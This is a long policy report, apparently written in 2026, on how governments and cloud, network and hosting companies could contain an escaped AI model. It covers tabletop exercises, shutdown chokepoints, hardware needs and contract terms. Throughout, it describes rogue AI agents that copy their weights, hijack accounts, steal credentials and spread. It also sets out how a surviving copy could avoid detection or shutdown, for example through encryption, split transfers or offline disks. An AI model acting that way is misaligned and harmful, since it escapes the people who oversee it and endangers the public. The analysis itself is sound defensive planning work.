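The British government reportedly spent the weekend asking for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one (The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*). At the G7 summit, officials discussed exempting "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). On 26 June, the US government, which had issued the order, approved the first partners to regain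 access, and all of them were American.

Few of these governments denied that the models could be dangerous. French President Emmanuel Macron was glad that Washington recognised the danger, but called its reaction "strictly nationalist" (Newsday (2026)). A Commission spokesperson described the risks as a shared challenge and asked that emergency measures not discriminate against partners. These reactions suggest that allies might accept a shutdown that applied to everyone and came with an explanation. Several French politicians, however, concluded that Europe should stop depending on systems that a foreign government can shut down.

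### The same order in the four-state scenario

The June order shows that one state can bind users everywhere without asking their governments, if a company under its jurisdiction controls the model. Judging by Anthropic's response on a Friday evening with little notice, a willing developer can stop serving a model in roughly three and a half hours. But Anthropic knew exactly which products to turn off. In July, OpenAI needed more than five and a half hours after an alert just to begin halting its tests, and ten days to shut down a version it had missed.

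In the scenario, the company in state A has already switched off its own copies, so a similar order from A's government would add little there. The stolen copies are running on rented servers in B and C, and nobody operating them will apply for an export licence. If A's cloud companies also operate in B and C, A could put pressure on them at home. But AWS only had to stop selling a named product when its supplier asked. A cloud company looking for a stolen model would first have to find out which customers were running it. In D, the order would probably have no effect.

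A ban by nationality could obstruct the response. Rozenshtein warned that controls on foreign employees might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign staff only in its second letter, two weeks after the first, and only for Mythos 5. In the scenario, A's company would need its foreign engineers in the first hour. Investigators in B and C might also need to examine the model or its technical details to recognise a copy, and an order like the one of 12 June would bar the company from giving them access without a licence.

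## What crisis exercises have found

Crisis exercises let officials rehearse persuading another government to shut something down, which no government had to do in June and July 2026. The usual format is the tabletop exercise, in which a small group talks through an invented emergency under time pressure. Players hear what has happened, say what they would do, and then hear how the situation has changed. Most tabletop exercises have no fixed list of moves, according to *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024). Players can propose anything possible in real life, and a moderator decides what happens next.

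A tabletop exercise can reveal whether officials know who is in charge, which facts they ask for first and where they disagree. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers and colleagues, 2026) compares tabletop exercises with cyber ranges, where technicians practise on simulated networks, and notes that tabletop exercises are cheap and suit people in less technical jobs. But because participants don't operate any machines, a tabletop exercise cannot show whether an order would reach the right server or whether the night staff at a cloud company would obey it.

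### RAND's "Robot Insurgency"

In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) give the fullest public account of an exercise about uncontrolled AI. They ran a scenario called Robot Insurgency four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours. Participants played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

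The four groups had 14, 13, 12 and 11 members, 50 people in all. Seventeen were current or former US officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. Everyone in the fourth group had worked in government, while nine of the 12 people in the third were junior analysts.

In the first turn, players learned of a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. Intelligence reports described similar attacks worldwide, but nobody knew who was responsible. The second turn was set a week later. Players now had confirmation that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread through digital systems around the world and were taking control of factories. The agents' motives were unknown, and they did not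 communicate.

In the first turn, the players chose a strategy mostly based on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If the culprit was a rogue AI agent, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks and stop the agent spreading. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so acting on a wrong guess in the first week could make the right strategy unworkable a week later.

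In the exercise's story, an expert told the players the answer a week later. Real investigators might wait longer. In July 2026, Hugging Face and OpenAI took about nine days from the first data theft to make the connection, although both were willing to help.

Players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. In the four-state scenario, the same reasoning supports suspending the suspicious accounts in B and C before anyone knows whether a person is directing the agents. The suspension is also easy to reverse.

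The players struggled more with larger shutdowns. In all four runs they wanted to switch off the systems at risk, but they did not know which ones were vulnerable, whether a coordinated shutdown was possible or what it would do to the economy. To decide which infrastructure to disconnect first, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They realised that many of the robots might be imports, in which case the government would need help from foreign manufacturers. Their ideas for attacking the agents ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, a last resort that RAND has studied separately.

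Every group said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital once the agents had spread. Players wanted a back channel to Beijing set up in advance because there would be no time to create one during the crisis. They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the emergency. Nobody played China, so the exercise could not test whether Beijing would respond through a back channel, or how it would react to being asked for help and threatened at the same time.

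Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some players thought civilians should help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. They agreed only that the government needed a communications plan. All four groups proposed responses that required large-scale coordination with companies and foreign partners, but only one pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telecommunications networks needed to coordinate. A written plan might prevent this kind of oversight, but participants indicated that the United States had not done the thinking needed to write one.

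### The Institute for Security and Technology's simulation

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation held on 8 April 2025 alongside a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington. Participants represented US bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign actors including China. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company. Later, they saw signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure, and heard that China might have achieved artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at virtually any intellectual task).

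The teams debated how to verify the intelligence, what response would be proportionate and how to contain the system. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these contingencies, and doubted that anyone could write one to cover them all. The organisers concluded that current crisis response methods may not suit the speed and ambiguity of AI emergencies.

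In its February 2026 report on loss of control, the Institute for Security and Technology wrote that two tabletop exercises had confirmed a gap in knowledge and perception about the consequences of losing control. The institute ran the exercises to test its working group members' suspicion that policymakers knew too little. Its account does not include the number of participants or the teams' decisions, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding the test was.

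### Exercises involving several countries

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on exercises about a related problem, AI misuse, in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior European officials played cabinet members. RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila developed the exercises. In the scenario, criminals carried out large-scale cyberattacks using FlowGPT, a fictional model from a company funded by the players' own government. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with published weights and few safeguards, so putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer solved the problem.

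The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they faced one. They could not check the model's risks independently, so they had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. Acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong project. The officials disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with a few trusted allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries. They also found international negotiation too slow for the crisis. However, each country played separately, so this finding reflects what officials expect of foreign governments rather than how real counterparts behaved.

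FDD's *AI Is Outpacing NATO's Hybrid Defense Playbook* (2026) describes a three-day multinational exercise in Bydgoszcz, Poland, in which NATO teams defended a fictional state against Ukrainian specialists playing a hostile neighbour. The attackers caused power cuts, flooding and a banking failure, and spread AI-generated messages to undermine trust in the government. The defenders protected critical infrastructure in two of the three scenarios. Some participants joined remotely from their home countries, and the teams struggled to synchronise their responses across time zones. Lieutenant Colonel Yvonne Rotter, who directs the German armed forces' digitalisation centre, observed that ministries often worked alongside each other rather than together and did not always align their public statements.

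Red Horizon 2018 was a crisis exercise with teams representing the United States, China, Russia and NATO. According to Harvard's Davis Center, an AI incident brought the American team within about five seconds of starting a nuclear war. The Americans did not tell the other teams, which found out only in the final debrief. It was a single game, but it shows that a government may hide an AI incident from others, a risk that an exercise with only one government cannot reveal. In the four-state scenario, officials in A might hide the escape to protect the company or avoid embarrassment, while the servers in B and C kept running.

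Other exercises have brought together useful groups but produced little public evidence. On 6 May 2026, the UN's computing centre, UNICC, ran a simulation in Geneva for staff of UN bodies and other international organisations. UNICC (2026) says that technical and leadership groups had to defend their decisions in a crisis where malicious activity was hard to distinguish from legitimate behaviour, but does not report what they decided. In June 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA brought together more than 50 experts for four hours. They included officials from foreign governments and staff from AWS, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). Companies like these would have to carry out a shutdown, but CISA kept even the scenario confidential, as is usual for such exercises.

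Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said in October 2026 that the G7 intended to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks to finance, but officials had not set a date (EconoTimes, *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks*, 2026).

The most common problems are missing plans and a shortage of independent information. RAND's American players and the European officials both needed technical knowledge that private companies held and wanted channels to other governments that they could open quickly. These problems appear even when one government plays alone. Concealment between governments and poor timing across borders appeared only when several teams had to deal with one another. The evidence for these last two problems is thin, coming from one game in 2018 and one exercise about a hostile state, but either could cause a response in the four-state scenario to fail even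 if every national plan were sound.

### How much the exercises prove

Some of the findings come from the exercise's format. Smith and colleagues withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn, so the players' wish for better attribution is unsurprising. They also set out to learn which capabilities and plans players wished they had, which almost guarantees a list of gaps. They write that they "chose to lean into" the risk of loss of control, and they made small changes to the scenario between runs. The gaps may still be real, but the exercise cannot show which one matters most or whether filling it would change the outcome.

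A vivid scenario can also be mistaken for a forecast. *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that AI companies have been rehearsing their response to a catastrophe, including a possible public revolt against their products. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) objects that news coverage treats such scenarios as evidence of the threat, a habit he traces through decades of debate about cybersecurity. The objection is fair, because a discussion among fifty people about AI agents seizing factories does not show how likely that is. The participants' confusion over whom to call or what to switch off is better evidence, because it concerns whether arrangements exist today.

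Agreement among the players is even weaker evidence. They can isolate a data centre without answering to the hospital that depends on it, or promise to cooperate with China without facing a hostile legislature. The RAND groups were also American in outlook, so their support for international cooperation is weak evidence of whether other governments would accept American requests. The three European sessions add other perspectives, but they dealt with criminals misusing a model, not with an uncontrolled system.

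### What a better exercise would measure

Smith and colleagues plan to rerun their scenario and give players some of the missing tools, such as rapid attribution. Comparing the results would help show which tools change decisions. To test whether the decisions would work, organisers would have to involve real machines. They could place a harmless test program on rented servers in several countries, warn a few executives at the hosting companies, and ask duty officers to find and suspend it over a weekend. FDD notes that NATO's cyber defence centre already runs an annual exercise in which teams defend thousands of systems against live attacks, so the scale is manageable.

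The organisers would know where every copy was and could record results that a discussion cannot provide. The incidents of 2026 offer rough comparisons for most of them:

| Measure | Comparison from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Time until the developer and the affected company compare evidence | Four days from Hugging Face's public notice |
| Time from an order to suspension | About three and a half hours from the US order to Anthropic's announcement |
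| Share of servers reached within a day | None |
| Copies still running when players declare success | OpenAI shut down a version it had missed ten days after its alert |
| Unrelated users cut off | The US order covered foreign nationals, but Anthropic had to cut off everyone |

Another useful measure would be the number of minutes until first contact with a foreign official who has authority to act, but the events of 2026 provide no figure for it.

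The four-state scenario could serve as the script. The company in A would receive its own logs, and the cloud companies in B and C would see only their customers' accounts and payments. Organisers would decide beforehand whether the servers in D held a complete copy of the weights, but tell the players only at the end. The teams would have to act without the confirmation that RAND's players received in their second turn.

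D also needs a player with reasons to refuse. Officials from a rival state may not attend, but an AI model could stand in for them. *Playing the Adversary* (George Mason University, 2026) describes an Arctic war game with 15 NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives. An AI played Russia, and each turn it had to weigh Russia's aims against the risk of escalation before making one decision. A model playing D could likewise refuse requests or demand concessions, though its behaviour would depend partly on the organisers' assumptions about D. Former diplomats who had negotiated with such a government could challenge those assumptions before the exercise.

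## Where AI compute and connectivity can be cut off

The players in RAND's exercise wanted to switch off the systems at risk but did not know which to choose or what else would stop. A chokepoint is a place where a few actors can cut off something a running model needs, such as chips, electricity or a network connection. The table lists the main chokepoints from narrowest to broadest. The times assume that the operator is willing to act. All except the developer's are rough engineering estimates.

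| What stops | Who holds the switch | Time to take effect | What else stops | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model at its developer | The developer | Hours, as with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 | Every product that uses the model | Reload the model and reopen access |
| Credentials and accounts | The company that issued them | Minutes, once someone has identified them | The rightful owner's access | Issue new credentials |
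| A cloud customer | The cloud company | Minutes, after a search of unknown length | Everything else the customer runs there | Restart the machines from saved disks |
| A data centre | Its operator, or its power and network suppliers | Minutes for the network, longer for power | Every other customer in the building | Reconnect and restart in stages |
| Licensed chips | The body that issues the licences | No working system exists | All work on chips without a licence | Issue new licences |
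| Domain names, routes, exchange points and cables | Registries, root server operators and network companies | Minutes for routes, about a day for names, longer for cables | Internet use across whole regions | Restore records and routes, reconnect or repair cables |

### From the developer to the data centre

Stopping the model at its developer is the most precise measure, but it is enough only while the developer's servers hold every running copy.

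If the developer rents those servers, their owner can also stop them. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The owner can halt a rented machine without logging in to it, which would matter if agents had locked out the developer's staff.

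Revoking a password or access key takes minutes, but a company can only revoke the ones it knows about. Some services keep accepting sessions that are already open, so responders have to end those too. They also need to replace every credential an agent could have read, including those it never used, because agents can leave keys for others, as OpenAI's did in July.

When a model runs on rented servers, the cloud company can suspend the customer's account if it is willing and legally free to do so. Finding the right customer is harder. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) suggests tracing a rogue system through its IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet, but warns that the search could be very difficult or effectively impossible. If the model has hijacked a real business's account, suspending the account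 also cuts off the business. Pausing the machines and saving their disks, rather than deleting them, preserves evidence and makes a mistake easy to correct.

If nobody can tell which customer is running the model, the next option is to cut off the whole data centre. Barnett and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward, technically, to shut down a system confined to data centres. Cutting the network connection leaves the machines on, so investigators can examine them, but the model also keeps running. Cutting the power stops the model at once but wipes the chips' working memory, including evidence of what the agents were doing. The weights stay on disk, so the model may restart automatically when the power returns unless technicians have removed it. Ordering the electricity company to cut the supply would not be enough, because large data centres have batteries and generators that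 someone on site has to turn off.

### Controls built into chips

Barnett and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for halting the development of the most advanced AI. They say authorities might need to be able to restrict training, inference (running a finished model) and post-training (adjusting a model after its main training). An escaped model has already been trained, so the urgent need is to restrict inference. Restricting post-training matters if someone who obtains the weights wants to remove the model's safeguards.

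The measures that would provide these capacities fall into six groups:

- locating chips
- controlling chip manufacturing
- monitoring how data centres use chips
- monitoring developers by other means, such as audits and whistleblowers
- limiting the spread of models
- overseeing AI research

For emergencies, Barnett and colleagues also propose finding the hardware that a rogue system runs on, slowing its spread through stricter identity checks at cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms, and installing automatic circuit breakers for stock markets, power grids and supply chains. As last resorts against a system that has spread to personal computers, they suggest research into electromagnetic weapons, "pervasive cyber weapons" and partial shutdowns of the electricity grid, but they are unsure whether stopping such a system is feasible.

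The paper grades each non-emergency measure by technological readiness. Tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and restricting chips at the data-centre level all received "High", meaning that no technological hurdle stands in the way. Restrictions built into chips and chips that report their own location received "Low", meaning that they lack even a working prototype. The paper's grades are preliminary estimates from July 2025, and a "High" grade does not mean that any government has the measure in place. The paper urges governments to start tracking AI chips internationally soon.

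*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes how chip designers could cap the number of calculations a chip performs, fix which chips can be linked together, or require an offline licence. A chip with an offline licence would work only until the licence ran out, and the issuer could stop it by refusing to renew. A chip with a 30-day licence could therefore run an escaped model for up to 30 days after an order to stop renewals. A shorter licence would stop the model sooner, but a fault at the issuer could also stop chips in hospitals and banks sooner.

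Al Ramiah and colleagues designed their scheme to prevent large training runs, and they acknowledge that the hardware changes in particular are not ready to deploy. Chip-level controls therefore cannot help in an emergency today. If such controls became mandatory, new chips would quickly make up most of the world's computing power, because the total roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). But chips last for several years, and the older ones could still run an escaped model.

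### Names, routes and cables

Disrupting the internet can make it harder for a model to copy itself, coordinate with other copies or reach new machines, but it does not stop the model from running. RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines how the United States might disrupt the internet worldwide.

The domain name system translates names such as example.com into IP addresses. Removing a single name is routine and affects only the services that use it. Shutting down the whole system would mean stopping 13 root servers, which have nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Twelve organisations run them, nine with headquarters in US territory and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Even if all 12 complied, other servers would continue to use stored answers, and Vermeer expects most lookups to fail only after about a day. An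 AI system that had saved the IP addresses it needed would be barely affected.

Connectivity can also be cut off at the more fundamental level of routing. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce which addresses they can reach. If the largest international networks all withdrew these announcements at once, almost the entire internet would become unreachable. But most of those networks are probably based outside the United States, and monitoring systems might automatically undo such a large change. Governments can more easily have routes withdrawn within their own countries. In January 2011, Egypt's internet providers withdrew nearly all of the country's routes in under half an hour on the government's orders, and restored them about five days later.

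The physical chokepoints are exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another, and the submarine cables that carry more than 99% of intercontinental traffic. There are over 1,500 exchange points and 600 active or planned cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt a significant majority of internet traffic. The remaining traffic could still use smaller exchanges, satellites and private links between large technology companies' networks. A complete physical disconnection would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and Vermeer considers it impossible in any useful timeframe. Technicians can plug a disconnected cable back in, but repairing one cut at sea takes a ship and often weeks.

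### RAND's three last resorts

Vermeer considered the most extreme case, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat to humanity and the US government. He chose three options that might have global reach and that the United States might be able to use quickly on its own: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and specialised AI tools. He left out measures such as cutting power to particular data centres because they are local.

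An electromagnetic pulse comes from a nuclear weapon that explodes high above the ground. It induces sudden high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics attached to them. Vermeer identified four assumptions that would all have to hold:

- **Damage.** The pulse would have to disable enough equipment. Buildings weaken it, and metal siding without windows cuts the field inside to about a tenth. Nobody can measure the effect on real data centres without setting off a weapon.
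- **Weapons.** The United States would need enough suitable warheads and missiles. One explosion produces a field near full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150.
- **Net benefit.** The attack would have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight back. It could wreck the power grid and leave the AI with shielded machines or backups.
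- **No retaliation.** Other nuclear powers would have to recognise that the explosions were not the start of a nuclear war.

Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four would hold. If responders knew which data centres to target, they could cut the power instead. The pulse would therefore be most tempting when nobody knew where the AI was, which is also when it would be least likely to work.

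A global internet shutdown would require control of foreign networks, and it would fail if the AI could route around the damage. Vermeer doubts that a highly capable AI would depend on domain names or the usual routes. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the system. People would still have to find and delete every copy, coordinating without the internet.

The AI tools come in two kinds. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would enter infected machines and delete the rogue AI. Both would have to break into computers, and a hunter/killer would also have to beat an adaptable opponent while staying under human control. Vermeer suspects the last two requirements conflict, because a tightly restricted AI may lose to an unrestricted one. The hunter/killer's one advantage would be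 computing power, since its operators could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI scavenged for chips.

Vermeer judged these tools relatively more likely to work than the other options, but highly speculative. The ability to break into computers has since become much less speculative. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarise a test in which an AI model with published weights built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Controlling a self-spreading tool is still an unsolved problem, and a government that released one would be breaking into computers in other countries.

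The study is preliminary, and it is pessimistic partly because Vermeer asked what one country could do at short notice against an AI that was already everywhere. He concludes that governments would have to rely on rapid local and regional measures, planned in advance and coordinated with partners. Preparing to use the narrower chokepoints is therefore still worthwhile, especially for the first hours, when there may be few copies of the AI.

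### What outages cost

Accidental outages give some idea of the harm a deliberate shutdown would do. On 20 October 2025, a fault in the domain name records of a single Amazon database service disrupted the company's Virginia data centres for about 15 hours. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated insured losses at $38 million to $581 million. Total losses were probably higher, since many companies have no insurance against such outages.

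In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, an insurer that specialises in outages, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, with healthcare companies losing the most. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 90 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand, and some organisations took days to recover. Recovery from a shutdown order could also be slow, even if the order were reversed quickly.

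The OECD estimated that Egypt's five-day internet shutdown in 2011 caused about $90 million in direct losses, the best-known figure for a national shutdown. The estimate excludes knock-on losses in sectors such as tourism, and most economies now depend on the internet far more than Egypt's did then.

These estimates measure different things, so they cannot be added together or scaled up to a worldwide shutdown, but they give a sense of scale. The CrowdStrike failure cost almost four times the $1.4 billion that Stix and colleagues set as the upper limit for a mere deviation. A government that caused similar disruption to stop an AI system would have to expect billions of dollars in damage. Suspending a few cloud customers would cost a tiny fraction of that, and a planned shutdown, unlike an accident, could spare hospitals and emergency services.

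### How little a surviving copy needs

How much a shutdown can achieve depends on how much hardware a model needs to survive. Suppose that the model in the four-state scenario has one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and that each takes up one byte. The weights then fill about 1,000 gigabytes (GB), and the chips have to hold all of them in fast memory for the model to run at normal speed. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 GB, according to Epoch AI, and a standard server contains eight chips:

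8 × 141 GB = 1,128 GB

One server can therefore hold the whole model, leaving 128 GB for the text its agents are working on. The older H100 has 80 GB, so the same model would need 13 chips, or two servers. Storing each parameter in half a byte makes the model slightly less accurate but lets it fit on one H100 server.

The table uses Epoch AI's sales estimates to show roughly how many suitable chips exist. It counts chips with at least 141 GB of memory that manufacturers had sold by autumn 2025. Epoch AI does not separate H200s from H100s, so the H200 figure assumes that H200s made up half of the combined sales from mid-2024.

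| Chips | Estimated number sold | Copies of the model they could hold, at eight chips each |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 and B300 | 2.5 million | 317,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1.1 million | 136,000 |
| AMD MI300X, MI325X, MI350X and MI355X | 0.6 million | 79,000 |
| Total | 4.3 million | About 530,000 |

Most of the underlying estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. The total is also out of date, because quarterly sales of new computing power have been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, as Bogaart and colleagues report. Nearly all of these chips are busy with other work, so an escaped model could not simply take half a million servers, but it needs only one server that nobody checks.

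Ownership is much more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about a quarter, mostly in chips of its own design, and Chinese companies had just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Bogaart and colleagues report that the United States has received 72% of the computing power sold since 2022. If those five companies and the US government cooperated, they could search or suspend most of the hardware that an escaped model might use.

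The 29% of computing power outside the five companies is still nearly six million H100-equivalents, out of a world total that Epoch AI puts at about 20 million at the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one H100 chip, so a server with eight H200s accounts for about eight. Watching only the largest sites would miss even more than 29%. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that just over 60 very large data centres, some still under construction, represent about 27% of the world's AI computing power.

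A single server is also hard to spot from outside. Eight H200s draw about 5.6 kilowatts at full power, or perhaps 11 with cooling and other equipment, which is roughly what nine American homes use. Satellite images or electricity records can reveal a giant data centre but not one server. At the prices Epoch AI collected, the server would cost around $300,000, which many companies and criminal groups could afford.

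Chokepoints limit how fast copies can multiply. Sending 1,000 GB takes about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, which is common between data centres. At 100 megabits per second it takes 22 hours, and at 10 megabits more than nine days. Forcing traffic onto slow links would therefore delay new copies considerably, but it would do little to stop existing copies from exchanging messages or sending commands to machines they had already broken into, because text takes up little space.

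They also limit how much the copies can do. One server can run many agents at once, but far fewer than a large data centre can, and each agent gets less computing time. A larger model would be easier to contain. One with five trillion parameters, for example, would need five of these servers with fast links between them. A smaller model might run on a gaming computer, where no cloud company could shut it down.

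In the scenario, suspending the accounts in B and C could leave the model with a single server in D instead of thousands of rented machines. Slowing connections out of D would give the other governments hours or days to warn cloud companies and replace stolen credentials. But no combination of these chokepoints can guarantee that every copy is gone. The weights could sit on an unplugged disk that costs a few hundred dollars, using no chips, power or network connection until somebody loads them.

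## What cloud, network and model-hosting companies can do first

Private companies operate most of these chokepoints, and they could act before governments agree that there is an emergency. Infrastructure providers, the companies that supply hosting, cloud computing, network access, domain names or model distribution, know which customer is using which service. Their contracts usually let them suspend a customer without going to court. *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises work by Heim and colleagues, who argue that compute providers can act as record-keepers, verifiers and enforcers in AI regulation.

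Each kind of provider sees a different part of an incident:

| Provider | What it can usually see | What it usually cannot see | Fastest useful step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | Account, payments, chips rented, how busy they are, volume and destination of traffic | Encrypted files and messages | Pause the machines and save their disks |
| Network company | Addresses, timing and volume of traffic | The content of encrypted traffic, or which cloud customer is behind an address | Block or slow traffic to an address |
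| Model-hosting site | Uploaded files, the uploader's account, downloads | What happens to a file after someone downloads it | Remove the file and list who downloaded it |
| Company selling access to a model | Prompts, answers, account and payments | Much of what an agent does on other machines | Close the account |

### What the contracts allow

AWS's standard customer agreement, updated in June 2026, lets it suspend a customer "immediately upon notice to you" if it reasonably determines that the customer's use "poses a security risk to the Services or any third party". AWS could therefore act before an escaped system attacked AWS or another of its customers. It can also end a contract immediately to comply with "requests of governmental entities", a phrase broad enough to cover an informal request.

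Google Cloud normally gives customers 24 hours to correct a violation of its acceptable use policy. An escaped model could copy itself elsewhere well within that time. But Google may suspend a customer immediately to protect its services or other customers, or when it finds "suspected unauthorized third-party access", which would cover a hijacked account. It may also do so for breaching restrictions that include the acceptable use policy, so it could probably skip the 24 hours for any violation of that policy. Google promises to explain an immediate suspension only if the customer asks.

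Under its subscription agreement, Microsoft gives customers notice before suspending service, "except where we reasonably believe we need to suspend immediately". For most subscriptions, it suspends only the "minimum necessary part" of the service, and only for as long as needed. Microsoft's terms for online services forbid customers from trying to gain unauthorised access to any device, account or network, so such an attack by an AI agent would be grounds for suspension.

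These are standard terms, and large customers often negotiate their own. Google's standard terms do not apply to a customer who has signed a separate version. An agent that had hijacked a bank's account might therefore be better protected against suspension than one that had opened its own.

### The first day at a cloud company in state B

In the four-state scenario, suppose the agents rent an eight-chip server in B at noon. AWS asks new customers for a valid email address and form of payment, and the agents could steal both. Cloud companies often limit how many powerful chips a new customer can rent, so the agents may do better to use an established business's credentials.

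By 1 p.m., the company can see that a customer has received about 1,000 GB of data and is running eight chips hard. Many legitimate customers who run published models look the same. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), software can distinguish AI training from other work when customers cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise what they are doing. Such software would not help much here, because the company already assumes that a customer renting AI chips is running AI and needs to know which model.

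Looking inside the server is difficult. AWS promises not to access customers' content except as necessary to provide its services or comply with the law. Google reserves the right to review a customer's data when investigating a possible violation. But the customer may have encrypted its disks, and some chips offer confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory so even the machine's owner cannot read it.

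At 2 p.m., the developer in A sends a warning with the time, size and destination address of the transfer it found in its logs. Without opening any files, the cloud company can now check which customer was using that address and whether a file of about the right size arrived. This works only for the first copy, because the sizes no longer match if the agents then send the weights on in pieces or compress them. The developer could also supply a digital fingerprint of the weights, but changing a single number in the file changes the fingerprint.

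Without that warning, the first clue would probably be a complaint from someone attacked from one of the company's addresses, and staff would likely treat it as ordinary crime. A cloud company sees much less than a developer that can read its model's reasoning, and even that developer misses a lot. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic's monitoring missed half of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten.

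Before acting, the company has to check that the warning is real, because criminals or the agents themselves could send a false one to cut off a rival or a hospital. It should first call the developer, which can confirm the facts, on a number it already has. If the account belongs to a real business, it should call the owner too. The company doesn't need anyone's permission to suspend the account. After these calls, it would contact B's cybersecurity agency and police, who may not be able to do much. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites an argument by Arnold and Llerena that US incident reports may stay inside state agencies with limited authority and too little expertise.

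By 4 p.m., the company could have paused the server and saved its disks. It should not close the account, because investigators will need the data and closing the account could put it at risk. AWS normally keeps a former customer's data for 30 days, but doesn't promise to do so when it terminates an account for cause or at a government's request. The company can spend the evening looking for other accounts with the same payment details or login addresses. Its counterpart in C may not read the warning until morning.

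### Identity checks

Know-your-customer rules, which require stricter identity checks, come from banking. Under a scheme that Al Ramiah and colleagues describe, large cloud companies would have to verify customers, keep records of their usage for regulators to inspect, report suspicious activity and refuse large amounts of computing power to anyone unverified.

Most such proposals target the training of new models, which takes far more computing power than running one. California's SB 53, for example, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. At 40% of peak speed, a server with eight H200 chips would take about 1,000 years to reach that total, so a check that started at that threshold would miss an escaped model running on one server. A lower threshold would catch more, but a customer could still split its work among several companies, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*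 points out. *Beyond Training* adds that companies selling access to finished models would have to check huge numbers of small requests, many of them sent by software.

Identity checks can also conflict with privacy rules, an objection that *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank. And they don't stop an agent that uses a verified customer's account. In an emergency, they would be most useful after a warning, when good records would help a company find related accounts quickly.

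### Liability and sharing data across borders

Fear of lawsuits seems to be a smaller obstacle to interrupting service than one might expect. AWS accepts no liability if its services are unavailable, and caps most other claims at what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Microsoft has a similar cap and excludes losses from business interruption. Some national laws override such limits, and people who are not customers, such as a hospital's patients, have not agreed to them. Microsoft's terms make customers responsible for ensuring that an interruption does not endanger anyone. That protects Microsoft, but patients could still be harmed if their hospital has no backup.

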